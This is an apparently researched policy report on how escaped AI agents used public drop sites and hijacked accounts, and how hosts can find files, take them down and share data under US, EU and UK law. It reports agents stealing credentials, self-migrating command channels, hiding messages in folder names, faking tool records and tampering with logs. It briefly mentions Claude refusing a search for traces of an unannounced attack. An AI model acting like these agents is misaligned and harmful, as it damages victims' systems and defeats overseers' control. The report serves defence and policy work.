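The readable material included a working Amazon cloud credential, which the agents uploaded two to three hours after it was issued and which stayed valid until 00:13. Anyone watching the repository that evening could have used it for several hours. The material also included access tokens and a database password with no expiry date. HiddenLayer reported all of this to the affected party and published none of the credentials. A criminal running the same kind of crawler would have had the same access, so an agent that uses a public drop site can unintentionally cause a second breach.

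Independent researchers found more traces of the attack after the companies disclosed it. Boyd Kane, a research fellow in the AI safety programme MATS with no particular security background, asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to search for them. In about a day, Codex found attack code in a public dataset that automatically copies the descriptions of datasets uploaded to Hugging Face. This archive wasn't built for security, but it had copied the code because the agents hid it in dataset settings, and it still held the code after the companies had tried to remove the evidence. The archive was offline by 9 August.

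In September, the much larger Swarm traces investigation used public evidence to describe previously unknown behaviour. Agents had searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information about their test, uploaded vulnerable software packages to Docker Hub, a public software library, and tried to build programs that solve the puzzles websites use to keep bots from opening accounts.

#### Detection or reconstruction

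Kane's work and the Swarm traces report each reconstructed an attack that had already been announced. Kane knew which company the agents had attacked, and roughly when and how, and confirmed some findings by matching file names against Hugging Face's published timeline. Looking for an attack that nobody has announced is much harder. A commenter on Kane's post had tried to do so with Claude, which refused because the search might uncover undisclosed vulnerabilities.

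HiddenLayer's case is less clear. HiddenLayer says its monitoring picked out the repositories during the incident, which no other outsider reports doing. But it published on 31 July, two weeks after Hugging Face had itself found and disclosed the break-in, and its report doesn't describe warning anyone while the agents were active. Most likely, software collected the files promptly and people understood them later. If so, HiddenLayer didn't detect the exfiltration in time to help.

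Someone could have noticed the theft, since the evidence was public as it arrived. Hugging Face had also sent every file in the two repositories to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware and shares them with paying researchers. So at least three organisations held copies of the stolen material, but they had no reason to look at those two repositories among all the others on the site.

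Public watching works better when an upload is itself harmful. On 24 November, the security company JFrog reported a new Hugging Face account whose supposed AI model was a program for stealing credentials. An AI agent had built the program for a human operator, and 14 seconds after upload it had run on the agent's own machine and published the agent's keys. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Scanners can recognise the code that malware uses to attack whoever downloads it, but a stolen archive need not contain any such code.

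### How much public sources can reveal

A few weeks before the July attack, Bollinger and colleagues examined what outsiders could learn about an escaped AI from public and semi-public sources, in a study for the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact. They reviewed research and held 14 interviews with experts in fields such as AI security, cyber operations and human rights investigations. They rated 12 kinds of observable trace by how feasible they are to collect and how valuable they would be.

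| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that users publish of an AI misbehaving | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than its goal requires | High | High |
| Network traffic to companies that serve AI models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what an AI is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies of an AI | Low, or high with regulatory access | High |
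| Purchasing, budget and regulatory records | High | Medium |
| Public repository activity, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Databases of AI incidents | High | Medium |
| Information about suppliers' security | Medium | Medium |
| Habits in an agent's choice of websites and cloud services | Medium | Medium |
| Oddities in how decisions are made | Medium | Medium |
| Activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low |

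The researchers assigned the ratings using their own judgement, informed by the interviews. They say nobody had tested their framework on a real loss of control, because none had been confirmed.

The table's row on unexpected connections and copies is the most useful for exfiltration, because this trace would show most directly that an agent had arrived at a landing point. However, the study rates it hard to collect without a regulator's powers to obtain private data. Public repositories are easy to watch, but the study gives them only a medium rating for value. The events of July broadly support both ratings. The repositories were an excellent record of what had happened, but the alarm came from Hugging Face's private security logs.

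User transcripts look less useful here than their rating suggests. The study cites the Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The observatory collected over 183,000 transcripts that people had shared and found 698 credible incidents of AI scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. Each transcript exists because someone using the AI chose to publish it. An agent working alone on a hijacked account has no user to publish its transcripts, although its victims or the readers of a public site may notice it, as the moderator of the German wiki did.

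Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open sources are "complementary, not primary". In their view, public watching can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence on its own. Its advantage is independence from developers, who can decide not to publish an incident but can't easily prevent outsiders from finding files that their agents left in public. The researchers therefore want an international monitoring network funded from outside the AI industry, and agreements that would give it access to some of the companies' private data.

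## Getting accounts and files taken down

Someone who finds stolen files on a public site usually has to ask the hosting company to remove them by writing to its abuse desk, the staff who handle complaints about customers.

### From the report to the notice

A useful report gives the exact address of each file, the time the finder saw it and a reason for removal that the host can check. *ReDence* (2026) used AI agents to find scam websites, reported them, and collected comments from 12 hosting companies on 104 of the sites. The companies liked evidence they could verify themselves because it saved their analysts time. Some reports also pointed to signs the analysts had missed. Two companies asked for the strongest evidence to come first.

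The finder doesn't have to show that an AI agent was involved. Posting someone else's working password in a public repository breaks most hosts' rules, whoever does it, and PyPI removed Claude's malicious package as ordinary malware. Encrypted files are harder to report because neither the finder nor the host can show what is in them. If the agent used a hijacked account, the real owner may be able to settle the report by confirming that the upload wasn't theirs.

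The abuse desk then checks that the file is still there and matches the complaint, and looks at who has been logging in to the account. It shouldn't test a leaked password by using it, because that would be entering someone else's system. The company that issued the password can check it safely.

Before blocking anything, the host should copy the files and save its records of uploads, logins and downloads. The download records are the best guide to how many strangers already have a copy. The host can then suspend any account that the agent opened itself. Suspending a hijacked account would lock out its real owner, so it is better to end all open sessions, cancel the account's keys and return control to the owner.

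The host or the finder also has to get leaked credentials cancelled and tell the victims. They can do both before the files come down. An issuer can often cancel a key within minutes without destroying evidence. Reaching victims can take longer. Anthropic sent notices of its three break-ins on 27 July 2026, and three days later it was still trying to reach one of the organisations.

### Who can act, and on what proof

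Several organisations may be able to stop the same agent, and they need different evidence. The table shows the usual pattern, though practice varies by company and country.

| Who acts | What they can do | What they usually want to see |
|---|---|---|
| File or code host | Remove a file or suspend an account | The file's exact address and the rule it breaks |
| Server host or cloud company | Disconnect a machine or switch it off | The machine's internet address, with logs and exact times |
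| Domain registrar or registry | Make a web address stop working | Evidence that the whole domain serves abuse |
| Issuer of a credential | Cancel it | The credential itself |
| Court | Order a company to act | Sworn evidence, a legal claim and a company within its jurisdiction |
| Police | Seize equipment and demand records, often with a court's approval | Evidence of a crime |

The issuer of a credential needs the least persuading, because it can look the credential up in its own records. Registrars, which sell domain names, and registries, which run whole endings such as .com, are poorly placed to help when an agent uses large hosting services. Suspending Hugging Face's domain to remove one dataset, for example, would take the entire site offline.

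Courts and the police can compel an uncooperative company to act, but they are rarely the quickest option. When Hugging Face announced that it had reported the July intrusion to law enforcement, its own staff had already ended the attack.

A cloud company can also stop a running agent by switching off the machine it runs on. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm among the ways providers could enforce rules. But providers may not be able to tell from their billing and usage records when to do this. A victim's logs showing an attack from that machine's address at a particular minute could be much stronger evidence.

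### Measured response times

Nobody has measured how quickly hosts respond to reports of escaped AI agents, so the best available evidence comes from scams and phishing.

In October 2026, *ReDence* reported 4,042 scam websites to their hosts as soon as it found them. At the first check, 17.7% of the sites were already offline, and a week later 41.3% were. Among the sites that went offline, the median time to do so ranged from 40 hours for fake banks to 163 hours for fake debt collectors. Hosts confirmed that the reports had contributed to 583 removals. It is unclear whether the reports contributed to the others, since someone else may have complained or the scammers may have left.

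Phishing domains can disappear much faster. For *INFERMAL* (2025), researchers reported 768 of them to 22 registrars, and these stayed online for an average of 70 minutes. Domains they didn't report lasted an average of 61 minutes, so the reports made little difference. The paper suggests that registrars may already have been following shared lists of phishing domains, or that other people were reporting the domains at the same time.

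Companies may be slow to act on reports of an escaped agent. They seem to be quickest with abuse they already know how to recognise, and an agent's store of stolen files is unlikely to be on a list of phishing domains. *ReDence* found a similar gap, with 34.8% of the sites that stole login details offline at the first check, compared with 12.6% of other scams.

Criminals can abuse other people's property for months, mostly because it takes so long for anyone to notice. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that detection took a median of 16.3 days for phishing domains that criminals had registered, but 86 days for legitimate domains that they had hijacked. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) examined hijacks of web addresses that their owners had left pointing to abandoned cloud resources, and found that more than a third lasted over 65 days.

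*Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024), which tracked malicious PDF files for 13 months, probably offers the closest comparison to an agent's staging account. Files in object storage, a cloud service for storing files, stayed online for an average of six months, longer than on any other kind of host. A storage provider has little reason to inspect a file that isn't disrupting its service, and a stolen archive would be even easier to overlook than a PDF that people are meant to click on.

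### The Nx leaks of August 2025

In August 2025, attackers used public code repositories as drop sites on a large scale. They published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool, on npm, a registry where developers download code. These versions searched each developer's machine for passwords and access tokens, then posted what they found in a new public repository on the victim's own GitHub account.

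According to Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise*, the attackers published the malicious Nx versions between 22:32 UTC on 26 August and 00:37 the next morning, and npm removed them about two hours later. GitHub disabled the repositories of stolen data at 09:00, after they had been public for around eight hours, according to Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025). A few more repositories appeared afterwards. The malicious versions could still run on machines that had already installed them.

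GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025) counted 1,346 repositories, of which 1,079 contained secrets. There were 2,349 different secrets, and about half still worked when the company checked. *Malicious Nx packages used in two waves of supply chain attack* reports Wiz's finding that 90% of more than 1,000 leaked GitHub tokens were still valid.

At about 16:00 on 28 August, 31 hours after GitHub had disabled the repositories, someone began using the leaked tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 5,500 repositories exposed in roughly ten hours, belonging to more than 400 users and organisations. GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories and found another 11,168 working secrets in them. The files GitHub had removed still led to a second leak several times larger than the first.

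GitHub had issued the tokens and knew which repositories contained them, so it was well placed to cancel them during those 31 hours. Cancelling them all would have interrupted some victims' work, but that would probably have done much less harm than the publication of their private code.

#### Why cancelling can matter more than deleting

Cancelling a credential makes every copy of it useless, including copies nobody knows about that remain after a file is deleted. GitGuardian records what appears on GitHub, so in the Nx case it was able to analyse the repositories after GitHub had deleted them, and a criminal could have done the same.

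Responders have to cancel the right credential. The agents that attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July 2026 used a leftover signing key to make a new administrator token. Cancelling that token would have achieved little while the agents could make another, so responders also had to deal with the key. Earlier agents had stolen the key six days before, but OpenAI had not yet discovered the theft, so nobody knew to replace it.

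Owners are also slow to cancel keys, partly because they may not know about the leak. GitGuardian sent 482 warning emails to developers affected by the second wave. A company that gets a warning has to find every system that uses the key before it can replace the key without breaking any of them. An issuer that cancels keys automatically avoids this delay but may break those systems.

Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but it had no way to invalidate the four private code repositories that the agents downloaded. The same is true of private documents and model weights, so the best a host can do is delete the files quickly. Speed could be especially valuable for a frontier model's weights, because they can take hours to download.

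### Set against the July agents

In under 13 hours, OpenAI's agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access in several clusters (groups of machines managed together). The table compares their progress with the takedowns described above.

| Time elapsed | July agents at Hugging Face | Takedowns elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 hour | | PyPI removes Claude's malicious package |
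| 1.2 hours | | A reported phishing domain goes offline, on average, in *INFERMAL* |
| 1.9 hours | Control of several machines | |
| 4.2 hours | A key to the company's private network | |
| About 8 hours | | GitHub disables the Nx repositories |
| Under 13 hours | Administrator access in several clusters | |
| 40 hours | | Median for fake bank sites in *ReDence* |
| 163 hours | | Median for fake debt collectors in *ReDence* |

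The agents' times count from their first command on a Hugging Face machine, at 16:07 UTC on 11 July. The takedown times count from different points, such as publication or a report, so the comparison is rough. Still, a response as quick as GitHub's would have come after the agents had a key to the private network, and one that took 40 hours after almost all of the damage was done.

Automatic systems can respond in time to prevent some harm, as PyPI's did, but its response came too late for some victims. The package had already sent a security company's credentials to a collection point that Claude had set up outside PyPI's control.

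On 19 July, OpenAI took more than five and a half hours after its alert to start stopping the tests, even though it owned the test system. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something serious. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or they must pause the activity. Few abuse desks could respond this quickly to a complaint from a stranger, but the July timeline suggests that responses need to be about this fast.

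### The staging account on Organization 1

OpenAI calls the storage service that hosted the agents' staging account "Organization 1." The agents found a customer's leaked login at 18:14 UTC on 9 July and uploaded their first material 45 minutes later. Until 13 July they used the account to store stolen credentials, replies from other services and attack code. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had harmed Organization 1's own systems.

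OpenAI discovered the account only after the 19 July alert, when its security team analysed a public file the agents had used to attack Artifactory. It then started what it calls a controlled process to preserve and remove the public files. By then about ten days had passed since the first upload, almost entirely because nobody had noticed the account.

The preserved files contained the Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI asked about on 20 July, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face had also found the same Organization 1 account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. With three separate matches, the two companies could be fairly sure they were looking at the same incident. If someone had deleted the files without copying them, OpenAI might have taken longer to realise that its agents were responsible.

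### Removing at once or watching longer

Investigators sometimes prefer to leave an account open because its next logins may lead them to other hijacked accounts, and they can see from new uploads what else the intruder has taken. Removing files can also warn an agent that someone has found it. On the German wiki, agents responded to deletions by making backup copies.

Waiting is harder to justify when the files are public, because anyone can copy them while the investigators watch. One of the Amazon credentials that HiddenLayer found in July worked for several hours after the agents posted it. Waiting is also riskier with agents than with most human intruders, since the July agents spread through several clusters within half a day.

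Copying the files and then removing them, as OpenAI did, seems the best default. It preserved the evidence that linked the two investigations without leaving stolen credentials in public. This approach gives up the chance to see what the agents would do next, but OpenAI controlled the machines they were running on and could study the agents' records there.

A hosting provider without that access has a better reason to watch the account, if it can limit the harm. It could make the files private, have the stolen keys cancelled and keep recording logins, with someone ready to close the account within minutes. The agent may notice that the keys have stopped working, so the provider might not learn much.

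If the agent is still running, the provider should also save the machine's memory before switching it off, because the agent's instructions and keys may not be on the disk. Cutting the network connection first would stop the agent from doing more damage while the provider copies the memory.

### When the agent or the files have moved

A takedown interrupts an agent only until it finds another place to work. If the host needs a time *d* to find and close each landing point, and the agent needs a time *m* to set up the next one, the share of time for which the agent has a working landing point is:

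*d* / (*d* + *m*)

The July agents took 45 minutes to start using the Organization 1 login after finding it. If *m* is 45 minutes and a takedown takes eight hours, the agent has a landing point 91% of the time. This falls to 57% if the takedown takes one hour, and to 10% if it takes five minutes. An agent with three accounts, each open 57% of the time and closed independently of the others, would have at least one available 92% of the time.

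These figures assume that the agent can always find another login. In practice it might run out, and every move gives another company a chance to notice it. But the July agents adapted quickly. They were back on the internet 47 hours after OpenAI brought a repaired Artifactory online on 6 July, although OpenAI had paused the cyber tests for part of that time. Later the same day they replaced their message board, this time writing messages in folder names.

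The agents were similarly flexible outside OpenAI. Hugging Face describes the channel they used to control its hijacked machines as "self-migrating" and based on public services. At one stage the commands came from a public Hugging Face dataset. Removing the dataset would have interrupted the agents immediately, but they could probably have switched to another service while they still had a way into the machines, so Hugging Face had to close that too.

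Copies are a separate problem because they can remain after the agent has gone. The fake OpenAI repository posted on Hugging Face in May 2026 collected its downloads within 18 hours, according to heise's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*. Automated accounts had inflated its likes, so the download figure may overstate how many people downloaded it, but removing the repository didn't help anyone who had already run the program. Kane found leftover attack code after the July cleanup, which suggests that companies should run their own search with an AI coding agent before they consider the job finished.

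### Ignored reports and wrongful takedowns

Of the 71 companies that hosted the scam sites in *ReDence*, 27 never replied to reports during the study, 18 acknowledged them without saying what they would do, and 26 confirmed removals. A company that doesn't reply may still have acted, so whoever reported the site can't be sure whether to take the complaint elsewhere.

This may be partly because abuse by a customer often does the host no direct harm. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), an interview study of shared hosting companies, reports themes including both a feeling of responsibility for internet security and the view that "our infrastructure does not care about phishing". Companies' legal duties after receiving a notice also vary.

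A finder can bypass the host and go to its network supplier, the domain registrar or a court. This puts pressure on the host but can also affect its other customers. One server may hold hundreds of customers' websites, and disconnecting it to stop one agent would take them all offline.

Mistaken reports cause similar harm. The AI system in *ReDence* flagged 4,054 sites as malicious, and the researchers confirmed all but 12 by hand before reporting them. Without that check, hosts would have received complaints about 12 sites with no confirmed scam. Reports about AI agents would probably contain more errors, because legitimate security researchers also publish attack code and sometimes deliberately leave fake credentials in public. An agent could also file false reports to get a defender's account suspended or to hide a real complaint among false ones.

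Hosts can limit the damage by starting with the smallest step that would work, such as hiding one file, and keeping a copy so they can restore it. A customer whose account was hijacked needs a quick way to prove it and get back in. Cancelling an exposed credential is usually safe even if the report is wrong about who posted it, because strangers may already have copied it.

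## What the law lets providers look at and share

Suppose an AI developer finds signs in its logs that one of its agents uploaded something to an outside account. The developer writes to the hosting provider to ask whether the account received uploads from the developer's network on the dates in question, and what they contained.

Under US law, the host may usually answer the first half, but it usually can't answer the second unless the account's owner agrees or the files were public. Under EU and UK law, whether it may answer either half depends on whether the disclosure is necessary and how it affects the people whose data it reveals. In all three places, a host can normally decline to answer until a court or public authority orders it to.

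### Searching before sharing

US federal law makes it a crime to access stored communications without authorisation, but the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* exempts conduct authorised by the provider of the service. A host can therefore search its own servers, subject to its contracts with customers. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015), codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, also allows a private company to monitor its own systems and the data on them for cybersecurity purposes, whatever other laws provide.

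The Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, binds the government, not private companies. But courts can treat a company's search as the government's, depending mainly on whether officials knew of or encouraged it and whether the company had its own reasons to search. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a federal appeals court held that Yahoo and Facebook had investigated a user for their own business reasons, even though they reported what they found. A host that looks for stolen files because it wants intruders off its platform is in much the same position, and a request from an AI developer doesn't change that. The FBI would probably need a warrant before asking the host to search a particular account.

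The law on automatic matching is less settled. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched illegal images by their hashes, and no employee had opened the files. The Ninth Circuit held that an investigator needed a warrant to open them. Two other appeals courts had allowed police to open files without a warrant after similar matches. If a host matched stolen weights to a developer's list of hashes and sent the file to the police, whether they needed a warrant to open it might depend on which court heard the case.

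A law that forced hosts to search for escaped agents could backfire for the same reason. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules encouraged them. Heim and colleagues cite cloud companies' duties on child sexual abuse material as a precedent for having the companies help enforce AI rules. But US law requires providers to report such material after finding it, and expressly does not require them to search for it.

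### The answer under US law

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers companies that offer messaging, storage or computing to the public. It separates the contents of communications, which include files a customer uploads, from other records about the customer. It also sets different rules for disclosing data to private recipients and to government ones.

| Material | Sharing with a private developer | Sharing with a US government body |
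|---|---|---|
| Account holder's name, login addresses, upload times and sizes | Host may share | Needs a subpoena or court order, consent, or another exception |
| File names | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Files in a private account | Needs consent or another exception | Usually needs a warrant, consent, or another exception |
| Files that the customer made public | Host may share | Host may share |

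Surprisingly, the U.S. Code lets a provider give customer records to "any person other than a governmental entity" (top row). So the host can tell the developer that the account received five uploads from the developer's network on 11 July, and how large they were, but it can't volunteer the same facts to the FBI unless an exception applies. The host's own privacy policy may still prevent it from telling the developer, since regulators can act against a company that breaks its published promises.

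File names fall between the two categories. In *In re Zynga Privacy Litigation* (2014), the Ninth Circuit defined contents as the message a person intends to convey, not data the system generates in sending it. A name like "part3.bin" reveals little, but a descriptive one resembles an email subject line, which the Justice Department treats as content. A cautious host would leave file names out of what it shares.

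To share the files themselves, the host needs one of the act's exceptions, and most of them fit this request badly.

**Consent.** The sender or the recipient can consent to disclosure, and so can the subscriber if the provider offers storage or computing services. The developer could argue that it was the sender, because its own program uploaded the files from its own network, so its consent is enough. This is a decent argument if the developer's logs match the host's, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

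**Protecting the provider.** A host may disclose contents when necessary to protect its own rights or property. Hugging Face could have relied on this exception in July, when the agents were inside its production systems. The exception doesn't cover protecting other companies, so Organization 1, which hosted the staging account but apparently came to no harm, would have had a weaker case.

**Emergencies.** A host may voluntarily give contents or records to a governmental entity when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. This exception doesn't let the host share them with the developer. Stolen passwords or model weights would rarely create this kind of danger on their own.

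**Evidence of crime.** A host may give a customer's content to police if it came across the content inadvertently and the content appears to relate to a crime. A host that found files by searching for stolen data would have a hard time claiming it found them inadvertently.

The law is much simpler for public files. In *Facebook v. Superior Court* (2018), California's supreme court held that a user who makes a post public has consented to its disclosure. The July agents put much of their stolen data in public datasets, so the host could have handed over those files without asking anyone's permission.

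There is also a dispute about which companies the act covers. It protects stored files when the provider may access them only to supply storage or processing. A California appeals court held in 2024 that Snap and Meta fell outside the act because their terms let them use customers' content for their own business. The state's supreme court then agreed to review the decision.

If the host refuses to answer, the developer can sue the unknown account holder and subpoena the host for records. Courts have generally refused to let private parties in civil cases subpoena contents from a provider. Police can use a subpoena to get basic details such as the customer's name and payment method, a court order to get more detailed records, and a warrant to get contents. They can also require a host to preserve evidence for 90 days, and then for another 90, while a developer can only request this.

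#### What CISA 2015 adds

CISA 2015 eases some of these limits by allowing companies to share a "cyber threat indicator" with each other or the government "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which overrides the Stored Communications Act. These indicators include information needed to identify a malicious command channel or describe the harm from an incident, including a description of what an intruder took.

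Under this law, the host could probably tell the developer that the account held part of an encrypted archive and a list of Hugging Face tokens. Handing over the whole archive would be harder to justify, because a description would usually be enough. Before sharing, the host must remove any personal information it knows is there and that isn't directly related to the threat. Courts have given little guidance on how much content an indicator may include.

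Breaking a consumer service's terms is not by itself a cybersecurity threat under the act, so an agent that only opened an account under a false name might not be covered. The act would cover an agent that stored stolen credentials in that account. It defines a threat by an action and its likely effect, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a program was responsible.

Sharing under the act is voluntary, so the developer gains no right to an answer. A company faces no liability under the act for declining to take part, and federal agencies can't use the act to make it hand anything over.

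The law is also close to expiring. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since let it lapse more than once between short extensions. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that on 8 December the House introduced a spending bill that would briefly extend the law again.

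Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Allowed to Sunset* explains that a lapse in the act removes the legal protections for sharing but doesn't make sharing illegal. In the worked example, the host could still confirm the uploads, because the Stored Communications Act allows that, but it would lose its best legal ground for describing the contents of a private account.

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he hadn't seen much change in sharing during the year of short extensions, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. Those organisations matter here because a small paste site or link shortener is less likely than a large security company to have an established way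 of sharing.

### The answer under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identifiable living person. This usually includes account names and can include internet addresses. The GDPR makes no general distinction between contents and records, so the host has to justify disclosing each piece of personal data.

The most likely justification for disclosure is legitimate interest, under Article 6(1)(f). The host or another party must have a genuine interest, the disclosure must be necessary for it, and the interests of the person concerned must not outweigh it. Recital 49, in the regulation's preamble, recognises network security as a legitimate interest when the processing is "strictly necessary and proportionate" and is done by public authorities, computer emergency response teams, network operators or security companies. An AI developer isn't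 obviously on that list, but this probably matters little because Article 6 also covers the interests of third parties.

Confirming the uploads should pass this test easily. The developer already knows its own network address and roughly what left it, so the host would reveal little beyond the fact that the material arrived. Giving the account holder's name is harder to justify, because the host could contact the customer itself. Handing over a copy of everything in the account would almost certainly fail the test.

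The closest EU judgment is *Rīgas satiksme* (2017). A taxi passenger in Latvia opened a door into a passing trolleybus, and the trolleybus company wanted his identity so that it could sue him. The EU's Court of Justice accepted that this was a legitimate interest but held that EU law didn't oblige the police to disclose the information. The case was decided under the GDPR's predecessor, which had a similar test. No EU court appears to have ruled on a request like the AI developer's.

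A cloud company is normally the controller of its account and security records, which means it decides how to use them. For the files that a business customer stores, it is usually a processor, which means it acts on the customer's instructions. If it hands over those files on its own initiative, it may become legally responsible as a controller and breach its contract. The simplest way to avoid this is to ask the customer for permission first.

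If the agent took personal data, the developer may have to notify a data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach. This strengthens the developer's case that disclosure by the host is necessary, because it can't describe the breach properly without knowing what was taken. If the developer is in the US, the host also needs a legal basis for sending personal data outside the EU.

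#### Notices and monitoring under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs what hosts do about illegal content. Article 8 prevents EU governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what customers store, so they couldn't order every host to search all its accounts for escaped agents. Under Article 7, a host that chooses to search in good faith doesn't lose its protection from liability for customers' content merely because it searched.

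A developer that knows where a stolen file is can send the host a notice under Article 16, giving the exact location and explaining why the content is illegal. The host must then tell the developer what it decided. If it removes the file as stolen, the developer learns something about what was there. A developer can't use this procedure to have a host search an account for unknown files.

Article 18 of the DSA requires a host to alert the authorities when it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. An agent attacking a hospital could trigger this duty, but an archive of stolen code almost certainly wouldn't. A host could therefore discover July's staging account and have no duty under the DSA to tell the police.

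#### Orders from another EU country

Since 18 August 2026, investigators have been able to get data across borders faster under the e-Evidence Regulation. A judicial authority in one EU country can send an order directly to a provider's representative in another. The provider normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency involving a threat to life or safety. Authorities can request basic customer details for any crime. For content and most traffic data, the crime must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years or be on a list that includes attacks on computer systems.

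The developer can't issue such an order itself, so it has to report a crime and persuade the authorities to act. Even then, ten days is twice as long as the agents' whole campaign, which ran from 9 to 13 July. At the start, a preservation order would often be more useful, because it makes the provider keep data for 60 days while investigators prepare a request.

An American host could face conflicting laws. The Stored Communications Act lets it disclose contents in response to a foreign government's order only if that government has a suitable agreement with the US. The EU was still negotiating one when it adopted the regulation in 2023. Under the regulation, a court can review such conflicts, but this would take more time.

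### The answer under UK law

The UK kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so the host's answer would be similar there. But the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes sharing easier by creating a list of recognised legitimate interests, which includes detecting, investigating and preventing crime. When disclosure is necessary for one of these purposes, the host no longer has to weigh it against the customer's interests.

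If the host refuses, the developer can ask a court for a *Norwich Pharmacal* order, named after a 1974 case. The order requires a company involved in someone else's wrongdoing, even innocently, to reveal information such as the wrongdoer's identity. It could be used against a storage company whose service an agent had used, but the applicant must show that somebody probably committed a wrong. Under a data-access agreement between the UK and the US, British authorities investigating serious crime can also send orders directly to American providers.

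### When the agent has taken over someone's account

A host can often answer a request about a hijacked account more easily because the account's real owner can authorize disclosure. Under the Stored Communications Act, the subscriber to a storage service can consent to disclosure of the account's contents, which appears to include files that an intruder left. In the EU, a business customer can instruct the host to share those files.

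The host has to make sure the consent comes from the owner. An agent that controls the account may also control the account's email address, so it could approve the request, refuse it or delete the message. The host should use a phone number or contact it had on file before the takeover. For a company account, the host also has to reach someone with the authority to consent.

An account owner can limit what they consent to share. If the account also holds years of private files, the owner might agree to share only what arrived from the developer's network on certain dates. In the EU, the owner can't consent on behalf of other people whose details appear in the stolen files, so the host or owner still needs a legal basis for sharing those details.

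The victim of the original theft can't consent in the account owner's place. Hugging Face's credentials were in the Organization 1 account, but Hugging Face was neither the subscriber nor the sender. The law protects the relationship between the host and its customer, even when the files belong to someone else.

A host could argue that it doesn't need consent, because the act's protection for stored files covers material received from "a subscriber or customer" and an intruder is neither. On a literal reading, the agent's uploads aren't protected. No court appears to have accepted this argument for a hijacked cloud account, and a host that can reach the owner has little reason to test it, since it can ask for consent instead.

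### When the account has no human user

An agent might instead open its own account under an invented name. The law may then have nobody's privacy to protect, but the host will rarely know this when the request arrives.

The GDPR protects living people, so an AI has no rights under it. A name the AI invents isn't personal data if it describes nobody. But if the AI used a stolen identity, the account details relate to a real person. The files in the account may also contain information about many other people. The host would have to treat the data as personal until it knew otherwise.

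US law is less clear. The Stored Communications Act uses the wiretap law's definition of a "user", which is a person or entity that the provider has authorised. The wiretap law defines a "person" as an individual, a government employee or agent, or an organisation such as a company. An AI is none of these, and most hosts' terms require a human or company to hold the account. But the ban on disclosing stored files refers to a "subscriber or customer", which the act doesn't define. A host could reasonably fear that an account with a password and a paid bill has a customer, even if an AI controls it.

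Courts have read similar words narrowly in other fields. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that "individual" in US patent law's definition of an inventor means a human. In *United States v. Caymen* (2005), another federal appeals court held that a man who had obtained a laptop by fraud had no reasonable expectation of privacy in its contents. These cases suggest that an agent using a stolen card would have no privacy claim of its own. Neither court decided what a provider may disclose under the Stored Communications Act, and no court appears to have ruled on an account run by an AI.

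However, if the company operating an agent had authorised it to open cloud accounts, the company would probably be the customer and could consent or object to disclosure.

Rules that depend on a crime are also harder to apply when no human was behind the act. Hacking laws generally require a person who acted intentionally or knowingly, and nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in at Hugging Face. If no person committed an offence, a British host might be unable to rely on the crime-prevention interest, and a European prosecutor might have no case in which to issue an order. This could become a bigger problem once everyone agrees that an AI acted alone. It should matter less in the first days, when investigators see what looks like ordinary hacking and don't know who is responsible.

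### Who has to report an incident

The AI incident laws examined here impose duties on developers but no similar duties on hosts. California's SB 53 was the first such law in the US. New York and Illinois have since passed their own, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

SB 53 gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

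- theft of, or unauthorised access to, model weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

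By this definition, a developer that lost its best model's weights wouldn't have to report the theft under the first category until somebody was hurt.

The July break-in apparently didn't qualify either. A state official told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, reached a similar view on three of the categories and found the fourth unclear. The fourth might apply, because agents faked tool records and tampered with logs, but it is hard to show that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe on that scale.

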